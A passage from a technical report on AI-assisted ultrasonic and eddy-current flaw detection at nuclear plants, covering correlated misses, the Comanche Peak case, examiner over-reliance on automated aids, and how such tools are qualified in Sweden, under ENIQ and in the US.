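Participants in the UK trial suggested a cautious rule for uses where failure would have serious consequences, which is to assume that the AI component has failed and see what protection is left. If the AI is a second reader, the examiner's 90 per cent is left, but if it is a filter that marks nothing, there is no protection. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK regulator, thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as a primary safety argument for the most safety-significant components.

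### Why two readers miss the same flaws

The 99.25 per cent figure holds only if the tool is no more likely to miss a flaw when the examiner has missed it. In practice, a faint crack is hard for both to detect. The table shows how shared misses change this figure if the examiner's and the tool's individual detection rates stay the same.

| Share of the examiner's missed flaws that the tool also misses | Found by at least one reader | Found when the tool is a filter |
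|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (independent) | 99.25% | 83.25% |
| 30% | 97% | 85.5% |
| 75% (the most possible) | 92.5% | 90% |

When the tool and the examiner tend to miss the same flaws, the tool is less useful as a second reader. It is also less harmful as a filter, because it hides fewer flaws that the examiner would have found. Even in the best case, however, an examiner using the filter finds no more flaws than one working alone.

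Buying a second model may not provide an independent reader either. Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* that developers often use the same public datasets, so separate models can fail together. Their examples are gauge reading and fire detection, but the problem could be worse for ultrasonic tools because real flaw data are scarce.

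In 2001, the Comanche Peak plant in Texas examined its steam generator tubes with eddy currents. A rule-based program did the primary analysis and a human examiner did the secondary one. Both failed to report a flaw signal from one tube that an NRC team later judged clearly detectable. The tube began to leak in September 2002, and the operators shut the reactor down about a week before its planned outage.

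NRC's *Comanche Peak Steam Electric Station* (2003) traces the miss largely to a reporting rule. Analysts had to report a signal if its phase angle, a property related to flaw depth, was below a limit. The limit was higher where the tube had a small dent or ding, since such damage can rotate a flaw's signal. This tube had a ding, but noise from the probe's wobble hid it. Both analyses therefore applied the lower limit of 84 degrees, and the signal, at 93 degrees, did not have to be reported.

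The program could only follow the rule, and the examiner, who could have reported the signal anyway, seems to have applied the rule just as literally. The plant had arranged two independent analyses, but both used the same probe, data file and reporting rule.

The licensee loosened the rule for the 2002 examination, which identified about 20 flaws in the stretches of tube between supports. The NRC (2003) reported in a notice to other plants that 5 of the 20 were found by both analyses, 7 by only one, and 8 by neither, so the two analyses together found 12. If the examiners had looked only where the program made marks, they would have found 5, unless the marks had helped them notice more.

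Independent readers with the same detection rates would have missed six or seven of the same flaws, so eight shared misses do not prove a correlation. The true number of shared misses was probably higher, because the eight were found by chance, when the plant used a more detailed probe nearby for other reasons, and a third analysis later found flaws in six more tubes.

Reviewers can also dismiss a flaw that both readers have found. In one Comanche Peak tube, both readers reported a signal at the same place, but the reviewers decided that it had not changed enough since 1999 to matter. A later examination found a flaw there more than 2.5 inches long, with a measured depth of 62 per cent of the wall thickness.

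### How the role changes while the software stays the same

Suppose a qualified procedure uses the tool as a marker, so the examiner has to read the whole scan. Late in an outage, the examiner starts reading only the highlighted areas. The software version, threshold and output haven't changed, but the examiner is now using the tool as a filter, and nobody has qualified it for that role. This is improper use even if the examiner finds every flaw.

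An examiner who skips the unmarked areas is unlikely to learn from experience that this is a mistake. In the illustration, skipping them loses fewer than seven flaws in every hundred. Most components have no flaws, so an examiner could skip these areas for years without missing a flaw, and each uneventful outage would make the habit seem safer.

Reading time is a more useful sign. PNNL estimated that a full reading of one head penetration takes 90 minutes. In EPRI's trial, analysts who looked only at marked regions took about 4 minutes, including extra note-taking. If the procedure requires a full reading and the logged time is only a few minutes per penetration, the examiner almost certainly didn't do a full reading. A normal reading time is weaker evidence that the examiner did, since a file can be open without anyone studying it.

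Managers can also change the role. A utility might start with the software as an extra check, then drop one of its two human reviews because the software seems to do the same job. The licensee's procedure has to specify the software's role, because the product itself may not prevent such a change. Framatome's *AIDA Integrated Data Analysis Platform* (2025), for example, advertises eddy-current software that can do fully automatic or manual analysis.

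### The case for filtering

EPRI's main argument for filtering is that it directs attention where it is needed. In the 2022 trial, the software reduced 4.4 miles of data to 463 feet, and the results matched those of the full analysis. In *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry*, Czeszumska (2025) of EPRI puts the time for a whole vessel head at under three hours and argues that this makes it practical to add an independent review and to let examiners finish a dataset without interruption. PNNL recommended both measures after studying human factors in missed flaws at American plants.

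This argument has some force, because the 90 per cent in the illustration can vary. An examiner may do worse when tired, and better when rested and with little to read. But closer attention to the marked areas can't recover a flaw outside them. With a tool that finds 92.5 per cent of flaws, even a perfect examiner would reach only that figure, and an examiner would have to accept 97.3 per cent of the marked flaws to match an unaided colleague at 90 per cent.

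Filtering therefore makes sense only if the tool misses almost nothing. EPRI accepts this, and its proposed test would fail a tool that left any flawed region unmarked. EPRI tried its head-penetration model on more than five times the data that a normal procedure qualification requires, and the model marked every flawed region. This is encouraging, but the model also marked between 13 and 59 per cent of the data, which EPRI attributes to the large number of flaws in the test pieces. A tool that marks more than half of a scan will cover some flaws by chance.

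Putting both of a plant's reviewers behind the same filter would also waste much of the second review. With the same illustrative figures and independent examiners, the options compare as follows:

| First review | Second review | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 99% |
| Everything | Marked areas only | 98.3% |
| Marked areas only | Marked areas only, same tool | 91.6% |

Filtering only the second review would cut reading time by nearly half, with a loss of less than one percentage point. A licensee that wants to save time could reasonably start there, if the qualification allows it.

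*Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (Lindgren, 2023) explains that the US Air Force already uses software to screen out data that show no sign of a flaw. People still check the quality of the data and deal with unusual signals, which statistical methods tend to dismiss unless the training data contain enough of them. EPRI has suggested that examiners could also review a margin on either side of each area the tool marks. That would help when a mark is slightly misplaced, but not when the tool has missed the flaw entirely. Having an examiner read a random sample of the unmarked data would be a better check on the tool, although a small sample would rarely contain a flaw.

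### Other forms of improper use

A tool can stay in its approved role but operate outside its conditions of use. Staff can also draw conclusions that the tool's output does not support.

| Form | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong material or geometry | A contractor runs a dissimilar metal weld model on a weld next to cast stainless steel, which its qualification does not cover | The material in the plant's weld records is not among those approved for the tool |
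| Wrong probe or settings | An examiner scans at 60 degrees and loads the file into a model meant for 45 | The set-up sheet and the conditions of use give different angles |
| Poor data quality | The probe loses contact with the metal for part of a scan, and the software marks nothing there | The expected background echoes disappear over the same stretch |
| Changed threshold | Someone raises the threshold during an outage to reduce false calls | The share of data marked drops suddenly between similar components |
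| Unapproved version | The supplier retrains the model on site, and the contractor uses it for the credited examination | The version number differs from the qualification record, or a reference file produces different marks |
| Output read as a flaw size | An engineer takes the length of the tool's box as the length of the crack | The flaw evaluation contains no measurement from a qualified sizing procedure |
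| Silence read as proof of soundness | A reviewer clears a weld because the tool's report is empty, although the probe could not reach part of the weld | The record cites the empty report but does not state how much of the weld the scan covered |

ENIQ recommends watching the false-call rate for early signs of trouble. Unflawed places far outnumber flaws, so it expects a tool given unfamiliar data to produce extra false calls before anyone notices a missed flaw. Oak Ridge's networks often marked nothing instead, so a sudden fall in the number of marks deserves as much attention as a rise.

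Poor data may need a separate check. Participants in the UK trial thought it would be hard to train an AI system to recognise a failure of its own equipment, such as a camera or lamp, and recommended a safeguard that does not use AI. For ultrasonic data, the examiner or a simple conventional program could confirm that the expected echoes are present before the model processes the file.

Comanche Peak also shows how much a setting can affect what a program reports. After the licensee loosened the reporting rules, NRC staff watched the program reprocess the data from 1999 and 2001, and in both sets it reported the place that later leaked. In 2002 the program was also set to ignore signals below 0.2 volts, a limit the human examiners did not have, and most of the flaws it missed produced signals below it. In the NRC mockup study, raising the detection threshold also caused the software to miss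 flaws at the tube supports.

A guide to assisted defect recognition from the standards body ASTM (2021) covers only frozen software. ENIQ describes a way to keep improving a tool within this limit. The plant uses the frozen model while a copy learns from new data, and nobody uses the copy's results until the copy has passed its own qualification.

A box or a voltage in the output may not be a measure of flaw size, even though it looks like one, as Box's repeated and zero-size marks show. In the mockup study of eddy-current software, overlapping rules produced five entries for a single signal, with amplitudes from 0.54 to 1.95 volts. An engineer would have had no good reason to choose one entry over the others.

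### Whether any plant has misused such a tool

No documented case of a nuclear plant improperly using a machine-learning inspection tool has turned up so far. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because few plants have used such tools, and a licensee that caught a mistake in time might never publish it. The risk is inferred from laboratory tests and experience with older automation.

The missed flaw at Comanche Peak is the closest known case, but the program there did not use machine learning. The program had passed the same qualification as the human analysts, and the plant used it as its guidelines required. The NRC team criticized the reporting rule as unsuited to the curved part of the tubes, where large wobble signals were to be expected. A machine-learning tool could cause a similar miss if its approved conditions of use were too broad, even if everyone followed them.

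In *EA-04-009* (2004), the NRC classed the finding as "White", meaning low to moderate importance to safety, and issued a notice of violation to the licensee, TXU Energy. The notice cites TXU for failing to identify and correct a flaw despite having data that indicated it, and does not mention the software.

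## Keeping examiners' trust in line with the tool's performance

A licensee can give a tool a sensible role and still have examiners who trust it too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting the tool's wrong output, for example by passing over a crack because the software did not mark it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring its correct output, for example by dismissing a marked crack as a weld boundary. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) takes both ideas from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. Their "misuse" differs from improper use, because an examiner can over-rely on a tool without breaking any of its conditions of use.

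### Why people misjudge a tool

Examiners rarely see a good tool fail. The first version of Box missed 7.5 per cent of flaws in PNNL's test. At that rate, an examiner who has used a tool on nine flaws has about an even chance of having seen no misses, and flaws are so rare at plants that nine could take years to accumulate. This estimate also assumes that the examiner learns of every miss, which is unlikely if nobody reads the data the tool left unmarked.

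False calls are different, because the examiner sees and dismisses each one. Nearly all the mistakes an examiner notices will therefore be false calls, so the examiner may naturally conclude that the tool is overcautious. An examiner who believes this may dismiss marks too quickly and also trust unmarked areas too much. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) warns that when a system flags nothing, reviewers treat that as evidence, even if it only reflects detection limits or incomplete training data. Stein writes about safety and regulatory review, but examiners could easily make the same mistake with a blank scan report.

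Some examiners may think highly of an AI tool before they first use it because the supplier has told them that it marked every flaw in trials, whatever those trials involved. Bertović found similar confidence in software among specialists who were developing ways to inspect copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. When she asked them to rate what could go wrong, they rated the search for flaws in eddy-current data as fairly low risk, partly because software helps with it.

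According to the research Bertović reviews, people monitor an automated system poorly when it is highly reliable and they have several tasks to do in too little time. Examiners can easily face that workload during an outage.

### How trainees handled an aid that made mistakes

Bertović, a psychologist who did this work at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, then tested what happens when people trust such software and it fails. She analysed results from 68 of the 70 trainees who took part. The trainees knew the basics of nondestructive testing but had never evaluated recorded data, so they first had about half an hour of training.

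Each trainee received seven eddy-current images of canister welds, which contained 36 indications from real defects. The trainee also received a report, supposedly from an automated aid, that gave the position and size of each indication. The trainees had to check whether the aid had found everything and measured it correctly. The experimenter had written the reports and planted seven errors in them.

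| Planted error | Number planted | Average number accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed indication | 3 | 1.75 | 58% |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 49% |
| False call | 2 | 1.07 | 54% |
| All errors | 7 | 3.79 | 54% |

Every trainee accepted at least one error. On average, they accepted slightly more than half of the seven errors, although Bertović's own summary gives the average as almost half.

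She told half the trainees that the aid was "almost always correct" and the other half that it was "not always correct". The wording made no measurable difference to how they rated the aid afterwards, so she did not compare the two groups' errors.

Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that only 57 per cent zoomed in on all the indications and only 39 per cent checked the size of all of them. Those who accepted two or three of the aid's misses had zoomed in much less often than the others. This fits the idea that people missed errors because they had stopped checking, but the less careful trainees may also have been less skilled.

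The trainees also made errors where the aid had been right. Fifteen per cent got at least one of these detections wrong, and 71 per cent changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that many had misunderstood the sizing rule or mishandled the spreadsheet used to apply it, so the 71 per cent is a poor measure of distrust. Still, 41 of the 68 trainees both accepted two or more of the aid's errors and made errors where it had been right. A licensee therefore can't assume that its examiners divide neatly into those who trust the tool and those who don't.

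Overall, the trainees raised the detection rate from the aid's 91 per cent to 94 per cent, but the share of indications sized correctly fell from 94 to 86 per cent.

These results give a rough value for one term in the marker formula, the chance that an examiner finds a flaw the tool has not marked. The trainees found 1.25 of the three unmarked indications, or 42 per cent, although their task was to check everything. Suppose that an examiner does no better with a tool that finds 92.5 per cent of flaws:

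| Share of marked flaws the examiner accepts | Flaws found with the tool |
|---|---|
| 90% | 86.4% |
| 99% | 94.7% |

An unaided examiner in the same illustration finds 90 per cent, so the tool still helps an over-reliant examiner who accepts nearly every correct mark, as the trainees did. At a plant, most marks would be false calls. Examiners would then have more reason to dismiss marks, so the lower figure is a real possibility.

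The experiment had no group working without the aid, so the trainees might have made some of the accepted errors anyway. Bertović describes other experiments that did include such a group. In one, a simulated flying task, people with an automated aid had a detection rate of 59 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for people without one.

A 2004 study of breast-cancer screening is closer to the work of an ultrasonic examiner. Experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, with or without software that marked suspicious areas. The software marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, put its marks in the wrong place for 11, and missed the other 9. Readers who had the software found fewer of the 20 cancers that it marked wrongly or missed than readers who did not. The software was much worse than anything a plant would buy, so the study is better evidence that the effect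 exists than of its size.

The mammogram readers were professionals, so over-reliance is not limited to beginners. Bertović also cites research in which more experienced airline pilots tended to rely more on automated cues.

### What a second person adds

People may try less hard when they share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and this could weaken the obvious protection of having somebody else check the work. Bertović looked for the effect in two experiments without an automated aid, using 20 ultrasonic images of canister parts with 37 indications.

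The first experiment examined the person who reads the data first. Twenty-nine people did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the same task after them. Their detection and sizing did not differ significantly between the two conditions. On average, they missed one indication and sized five or six incorrectly.

In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report by a supposed partner. It contained 13 errors: three misses, eight wrong sizes and two false calls. Bertović told some of the checkers that the partner had years of experience and told the others nothing about the partner. This made no difference either. The checkers corrected many of the misses and false calls, but the report had as many sizing errors after they checked it as before.

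These results don't show that checkers at a plant keep up their effort. About a third of the partner's work was wrong, partly because four unplanned errors had slipped into the material, and only five participants rated the partner's performance above their own. Anyone would check such a colleague carefully. Plants need to know whether people keep checking a colleague or a tool that has been right for months.

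Bertović describes other studies that did find a loss of effort. In one, people checked an automated system less often if they believed that a partner was also monitoring it. In another, two-person crews in a flight simulator were no better than individuals at catching an aid's errors. The second result matters most for assisted analysis, because it suggests that a second examiner who starts from the same marks as the first may add little protection.

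In a 1986 survey, 66 per cent of practitioners thought they were unlikely to find an indication that a colleague had missed.

### What examiners say about their working conditions

Examiners will use AI tools in a job that is already difficult. EPRI describes plant examination as "one of the most extreme working environments possible" from a human factors perspective. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) brings together five years of NRC research, including interviews with 37 examiners. In the missed flaws it reviews from encoded examinations, the recorded data showed the flaw, so better ultrasonic equipment alone would not have prevented the misses.

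In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, Sanquist and Harrison (2021) counted how often each topic came up. Seven of the 37 examiners worked with encoded data, the kind that current AI tools for head penetrations process. They had between 10 and 38 years of experience.

| Subject | Comments | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and experience | 29 | 7 |
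| The examiner's own way of working | 28 | 6 |
| Complexity of the task | 25 | 6 |
| Time pressure | 11 | 5 |
| Workload, stress and fatigue | 7 | 3 |
| Noise | 0 | 0 |

The counts are only a rough guide to importance. Fatigue and noise rank low here, yet NRC inspectors named both as possible contributors to the missed flaw at the Shearon Harris plant. Examiners may get used to such conditions or fail to notice their effects. Most of the seven did say they needed a separate room for analysis, and one started over after any interruption.

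The NRC and EPRI also interviewed 61 examiners, 33 from vendors and 28 from utilities, about manual examination. These interviews probably overlap with the 37. NRC's *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (2018) lists issues the examiners raised, including time pressure, distraction, access to practice samples and opportunities for feedback. Examiners therefore raised the lack of feedback as an issue before AI tools arrived.

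Over-reliance predates AI tools. Sanquist and colleagues list accepting the previous interpretation of the data as a known type of error, and they connect it with the flaw that examiners at the Palisades plant repeatedly missed. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of report" for the same mistake, in which they miss an abnormality because an earlier report did not mention it. An AI tool gives examiners another earlier opinion, which arrives faster and looks more objective than a colleague's.

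### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Practice on cases where the tool fails** has the best support. Bertović cites experiments in which a general warning that an aid could be wrong did little to reduce over-reliance. People who experienced actual failures during training checked more afterwards and spent longer investigating faults. Her own results also support this kind of practice, but more weakly. Trainees who noticed one of the aid's seven errors within the first seven indications accepted 2.9 of the errors on average, compared with 4.1 for those who noticed one later. However, careful people would both notice errors sooner and accept fewer of them.

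Such training can also make examiners trust the tool too little. In a series of military target-detection experiments, between 67 and 84 per cent of participants under-relied on an aid, and they strongly tended to prefer their own judgement after seeing it fail. A practice set should therefore include plenty of correct output, and the trainer should explain each failure. Bertović cites research showing that people judge an aid better when they know why it errs. Oak Ridge's experiments provide good teaching cases, such as the network that marked nothing after the beam angle changed.

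**Seeded test flaws** would give examiners the feedback that normal work lacks. A trainer could add virtual flaws to recorded scans, including some that the tool leaves unmarked, and tell each examiner how many they found. The evidence is indirect. In one of the monitoring experiments that Bertović describes, people who expected feedback on their individual performance reduced their effort less when they shared a task. A few seeded flaws also give little information about any one examiner. Someone who misses a quarter of unmarked flaws would still find all of them in a ten-flaw exercise about one time in eighteen, so the licensee would have to pool results over several outages or examiners. Seeded scans should also stay out of the official data, where somebody could mistake a virtual flaw for a real one.

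Examiners who **judge the data before seeing an aid's output** can't copy its marks. Bertović recommends that a second reader know nothing of the first reader's results. Sanquist and Harrison report that one American vendor already has two analysts read encoded data without seeing each other's work. But neither they nor Bertović compared examiners who saw an aid's output before judging the data with those who saw it after.

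This remedy also takes a lot of examiner time because it requires a full reading, but a licensee could apply it to a sample. Reading 16 of 78 head penetrations blind, at 90 minutes each, would take 24 hours, and the licensee would learn something about either the tool or the examiner from each disagreement.

**Rotation** mainly addresses fatigue. Sanquist and colleagues recommend regular breaks and shifts that move forward, from day to afternoon to night. Research on industrial safety has found that risk is about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and that it rises 36 per cent by the fourth night in a row. This doesn't show that rested people rely on a tool more sensibly, though they plausibly check more. Rotating examiners between assisted and unaided work might also protect their skills. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing*, the abstract of a 2025 presentation,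 lists loss of skill among the challenges of AI in this field but reports no measurements of it.

**Showing the tool's uncertainty** has the weakest case so far. A score beside each mark could help an examiner decide which marks deserve more time, but it doesn't help them find a flaw the tool failed to mark. Scores for unmarked areas could do harm, because a model given unfamiliar data may score a real crack very low. A warning that the whole file looks unlike the training data would probably be more useful, but a licensee should ask for proof that it works before relying on it.

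### Whether AI would help tired examiners

EPRI argues that assisted analysis removes many of the conditions in which people make mistakes. Czeszumska says the time saved by filtering helps counter fatigue and distraction, which Sanquist and colleagues list among the causes of missed flaws. With only about 2 minutes of reading per penetration, examiners would have fewer chances to be interrupted.

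The studies of radiologists that Sanquist and Harrison review partly support this argument. Distraction made radiologists slower and less accurate on subtle cases, and they spent less time on images after an interruption. However, when one hospital had an assistant screen calls to the reading room, interruptions fell by 71 per cent and accuracy did not change, so better working conditions don't automatically make readings more accurate.

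The benefit also depends on how the licensee uses the time saved. It could add a second review or shorten shifts, but it could also shorten the outage or reduce the team, which would bring the pressure back. Sanquist and colleagues warn more generally that technology meant to solve one human factors problem usually creates others. They want a detailed analysis of tasks and errors before anyone changes the ASME Code or the qualification tests.

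An experiment could settle much of this. Qualified examiners would read the same kinds of scan without the tool, with it as a marker, and with it as a filter, both when rested and near the end of a night shift with normal interruptions. Researchers would count the flaws found, separating those the tool had marked from those it had missed. If EPRI is right, the tool should help most on the night shift, and the gain there should outweigh any increase in unmarked flaws that examiners miss.

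The experiment would need roughly 430 flaw readings in each condition to show a difference between 90 and 95 per cent detection, for instance 22 examiners reading 20 flaws each. It could need more, because readings by the same examiner tend to resemble one another.

Flaws the tool fails to mark are harder to study, because examiners will learn to distrust a tool that misses many flaws during the test, as probably happened to some extent in Bertović's study. She suggests a long run of correct output followed by a single failure. That is realistic, but each examiner then provides only one result, so even 60 examiners would give only a rough estimate of how often people catch a miss.

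The industry has begun to discuss the subject with the regulator. NRC's agenda for its January meeting (NRC, 2026) includes an industry talk called "Human Factors and AI for NDE", and NRC lists the slides among the meeting documents. If a supplier makes the fatigue argument, the licensee should ask whether anyone has tested it on qualified examiners, and how many of the tool's misses those examiners caught.

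## Qualifying the tool, the procedure and the people together

Sweden is the best example of qualification in practice because it has put a machine-learning tool through its normal process. The Swedish nuclear power companies' *PBM2 Qualification Scheme for Qualification of NDE Systems in Sweden* (2021) sets out who does what. *Qualification Process* (Hjern, 2022) explains how the Swedish Qualification Centre (SQC) runs and marks the tests. Both documents apply to any examination method.

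### How a Swedish qualification works

The licensee first sets the detection target, which is the smallest flaw that the examination must dependably find. It calculates the largest flaw the component could safely contain, then subtracts the growth it expects before the next examination and often the likely sizing error as well. For example, if a part is safe with a crack up to 10 mm deep, cracks could grow by 4 mm between examinations, and depth measurements can be wrong by 2 mm, the detection target would be 4 mm. A tool that missed a 3 mm crack would not have failed, because the crack would still be within the safe depth at the next examination.

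The contractor then writes the procedure. It has to name the components, materials, flaw types, probes and settings, and explain how to check the quality and coverage of the data. Hjern adds that it must leave no room for interpretation, so that anyone who follows it reaches the same conclusion. For an AI tool, the procedure surely has to state whether the examiner reads all the data or only the areas the tool marks.

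Alongside the procedure, the contractor prepares a technical justification, which collects evidence from physics, computer models and experiments that the examination should work. It identifies the settings that matter most and how far each can vary. It must also include an argument that the examination will work on flaw types missing from the test pieces.

The practical tests come next. In the open test, candidates may know where the flaws are. SQC watches them calibrate the equipment, collect the data and analyse it, mainly to check that the procedure works as written. In the blind test, each examiner must find flaws whose positions SQC keeps secret. The test pieces normally have about twice as much sound metal as flawed metal, measured by length.

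| | Procedure (usually open pieces) | Examiner (blind pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | Generally at least 10 | Set case by case |
| Flaws to find | All those at or above the detection target | 80% if there are 10 or more, otherwise all |
| False calls allowed | 20% of the number of flaws | The same for 10 or more flaws, and between 0 and 2 for 5 to 9 flaws |
| How long the result is valid | No limit, unless something significant changes | 5 years |

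The pass mark for examiners is fairly lenient. An examiner who finds 70 per cent of flaws in the long run would find at least eight out of ten in more than a third of tests. SQC partly makes up for this by failing anyone who misses a flaw as deep as the largest one the component could safely contain.

The limit on false calls would be very strict if it applied to an AI tool's own marks. PNNL's test of Box had 40 flaws, so the limit would be 8 false calls, but Box made about 47. The limit therefore makes sense only for the calls that remain after the examiner reviews the marks.

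If everyone passes, SQC issues certificates and records what they cover. During the examination at the plant, the licensee has to report any departure from the qualified technique to SQC, which can withdraw the qualification. The licensee can appeal to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. A separate accredited body confirms that the plant used a qualified system and examined everything it had planned to.

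SQC can qualify the equipment, procedure and people separately or as one system. If it qualifies them as one system, changing any part, even replacing one examiner, requires reassessing the whole system. A licensee that expects to update its AI model would probably find separate certificates easier to manage.

### What ENIQ adds for machine learning

ENIQ published Issue 1 of its recommended practice in June 2021, and a licensee should check for a later issue before relying on the details. Iikka Virkkunen, the chief executive of Trueflaw, and Ola Johansson of SQC helped draft Issue 1, along with six other people from industry, research and qualification bodies. Both organisations therefore already knew the guidance well when Trueflaw supplied the first tool to go through such a qualification and SQC judged the tool.

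A conventional qualification can use few test flaws because engineers can use physics to predict whether the probe will detect many others. If a probe detects a badly tilted crack at the far side of a weld, an engineer can argue that it will also detect an upright crack nearby. This reasoning is unreliable for a trained model, which may miss a flaw that any examiner would notice. ENIQ therefore expects the technical justification to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning.

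It also widens the idea of a worst-case flaw, which traditionally means one that reflects sound poorly. For a machine-learning tool, it can also mean a type of flaw that was scarce in the training data, even if its signal is clear. In the training data for EPRI's 2022 model for head penetrations, all the flaws running around the tube were virtual, so a good test of that model would include plenty of real ones.

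ENIQ wants three separate sets of data:

- The developer uses the training set to adjust the model.
- The developer uses the test set to see how well training is going.
- The qualification body designs and controls the qualification set, and uses it for nothing else.

The third set is necessary because developers keep whichever version scores best on the second. After they have compared enough versions, the best score may be partly due to chance.

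The supplier has to describe its data well enough for others to judge whether the data cover the examination's aim. The data must include typical harmless signals as well as flaws, and the supplier has to disclose any that are simulated or altered. The supplier should also show how performance changes as it adds data, which indicates whether the model has enough data. ENIQ sets no minimum number of examples. It also suggests training several models on different parts of the data. If their results differ widely, the chosen model's performance may be due to chance.

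ENIQ recommends replacing the open and blind stages of the practical test with a single blind trial. The model should have no prior information about the test pieces. The trial can include flaws smaller than the detection target. The tool does not have to find these, but its results on them show how much margin it has. If the target is 4 mm, a tool that also finds most 3 mm cracks is a safer choice than one that starts to miss them at 3.9 mm.

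Two parts of the guidance are less convincing. ENIQ justifies the single trial partly by saying that "the role of the operator is diminished". This is true when the tool is the sole analyst, but in assisted analysis the examiner still makes every call. ENIQ also accepts that a tool might sometimes qualify without a practical trial, if people have used it in similar settings and can show that its input data have not changed. That would be hard to show, since even skipping a gain adjustment sharply reduced detection at Oak Ridge.

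### The Ringhals qualification

EPRI, which helped build the tool, published the fullest public account of the Ringhals case in its magazine, EPRI Journal. The account describes the steps in detail but gives few figures, and no independent source has published a comparable one.

Trueflaw developed the model in 2020. According to Virkkunen's Finnish slides, *Tekoäly helpottaa laatutason tarkastuksia* (2025), the model found every flaw in a set of qualification data in 2021 and then went through American field trials in 2022 and 2023. Vattenfall wanted to shorten its outages, so it decided to have the software screen all the data before examiners saw them. Leif Esp of EPRI, who worked with Vattenfall on the project, called this "kind of an aggressive first step".

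The examination contractor was WesDyne. Sweden's accreditation agency, Swedac, has approved the company to carry out tests using procedures qualified by a body that the regulator accepts (*WesDyne Sweden AB*). Ringhals had no suitable mockups, so EPRI shipped some from its American programme. SQC approved the mockups after reviewing their technical details.

The qualification had an open stage and a blind stage, as is usual in Sweden, rather than the single trial that ENIQ recommends. In the blind stage, the software had to mark every known flaw before any examiner could look at the data, and it did. The examiners then received the marked areas, along with access to the rest of the data, and all of them passed their own part of the test.

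ASNT dates the first use in a qualified examination to 3 June 2025, while Virkkunen dates both the qualification and the first qualified examination to May. The examination may have started in May and continued into June. The order matters more than the exact dates, and both accounts are consistent with the qualification coming first.

Public accounts give the component and the two reactors the certificate covers, but not its other conditions, such as the detection target, the probes and the model version. They also omit the number of flaws in the blind test, the number of examiners who took it and the number of false calls. The result that "everybody passed" would be much stronger evidence if twenty examiners took the test than if three did.

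The mockups used in the blind test may not have been new to the software. EPRI had trained the model partly on data from open mockups, and by 2022 it had also run the model on a large amount of mock qualification data. If any of those data came from the pieces that EPRI later sent to Sweden, the test was fully blind only for the examiners. SQC may well have checked this, and EPRI may have kept the test pieces out of its earlier work. A regulator that wants to rely on the Ringhals result should still ask for a list of the pieces and every earlier use of their data.

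At the first outage, the examiners didn't trust the software and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and at the second outage Vattenfall used it fully from the start. Reading everything at first was sensible, and other licensees should do the same. But how much reassurance this gave depends on how many flaws the vessel heads contained, which EPRI Journal does not report. If there were none, the examiners would have found no misses even with a poor tool.

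EPRI Journal reports that the software reduced examination time, but again gives no figure. It describes the case as the first AI application at a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval.

### The American route

An American contractor would have to pass a performance demonstration under Appendix VIII of the ASME Code, which EPRI administers. In 2022, EPRI outlined how this could work for a procedure in which examiners look only at marked areas. The contractor would first write the AI analysis into its procedure and hand over the frozen model. The test would then have four steps:

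1. The team collects ultrasonic data from the test pieces in the usual way.
2. The ML box processes the data and marks the suspicious regions.
3. The qualification body checks whether the software has marked every flawed region. If it has not, the test ends in failure.
4. The candidate reviews only the marked regions, and the qualification body applies its normal limits for detection and false calls to the candidate's decisions.

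Candidates at Ringhals could look at the whole dataset, but candidates under EPRI's outline would see only what the software had marked. EPRI's version is therefore a better test of software used as a filter. Passing it would not show that a candidate can read unmarked data, however, so the result could not support a procedure that requires reading the whole dataset.

EPRI's outline has since become a qualification protocol, but the public record does not show a finished version. In February 2025 EPRI was still working on it. In November 2025 Virkkunen described the American programme as ready for qualification, which may mean only that it could accept a tool for testing. The industry's presentation to the NRC in January 2026 still had "development" in its title. In August 2026 EPRI Journal reported that EPRI was building a process to requalify a tool whenever its algorithm changes. Testing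 a frozen model for the first time seems easier than dealing with updates, which remains unsettled.

*NDE-related Action Items* (Orihuela and Swain, 2025) lists two proposed changes to the ASME Code that were in progress in January 2025. One would add definitions of "algorithm", "assisted data analysis", "autonomous data analysis" and "machine learning" to the glossary of Section XI. The other would revise Article VIII-4200, which already deals with computerised algorithms, to give guidance on using and qualifying machine learning. Neither had a ballot number at the time, and it is unclear whether ASME has since approved them. ASME's *BPVC November 2025 Schedule* (2025) lists a separate working group on assisted analysis, under the part of the Code that covers examination methods.

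After ASME approves a change, the NRC still has to adopt it. In February 2026, the NRC was only proposing to adopt the 2023 edition (*Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, NRC, 2026). ASME publishes a new edition every two years. With the same delay, the NRC would propose adopting a 2027 edition in about 2030.

Contractors may not have to wait that long. Under Appendix VIII, a procedure qualifies mainly by its results on test pieces, and EPRI has already invited vendors to prepare AI-assisted procedures. But if a contractor goes ahead under the present text, much would depend on how EPRI and the NRC interpret an article written for older software. The contractor would be wise to get their interpretation in writing before paying for a test.

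### How much a perfect score proves

If a tool finds 90 per cent of flaws in the long run, the chance that it finds 29 out of 29 is 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 per cent. A worse tool would have a smaller chance. So if a tool finds all 29, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its detection rate is above 90 per cent. A test with 28 flaws is slightly too small, because the chance of finding them all would be 5.2 per cent.

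Engineers call this standard 90/95. Virkkunen gives it as the requirement in aerospace and in oil and gas, while nuclear plants use schemes such as ENIQ's and EPRI's. The same calculation gives the strength of other perfect scores:

| Flaws in the test, all found | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

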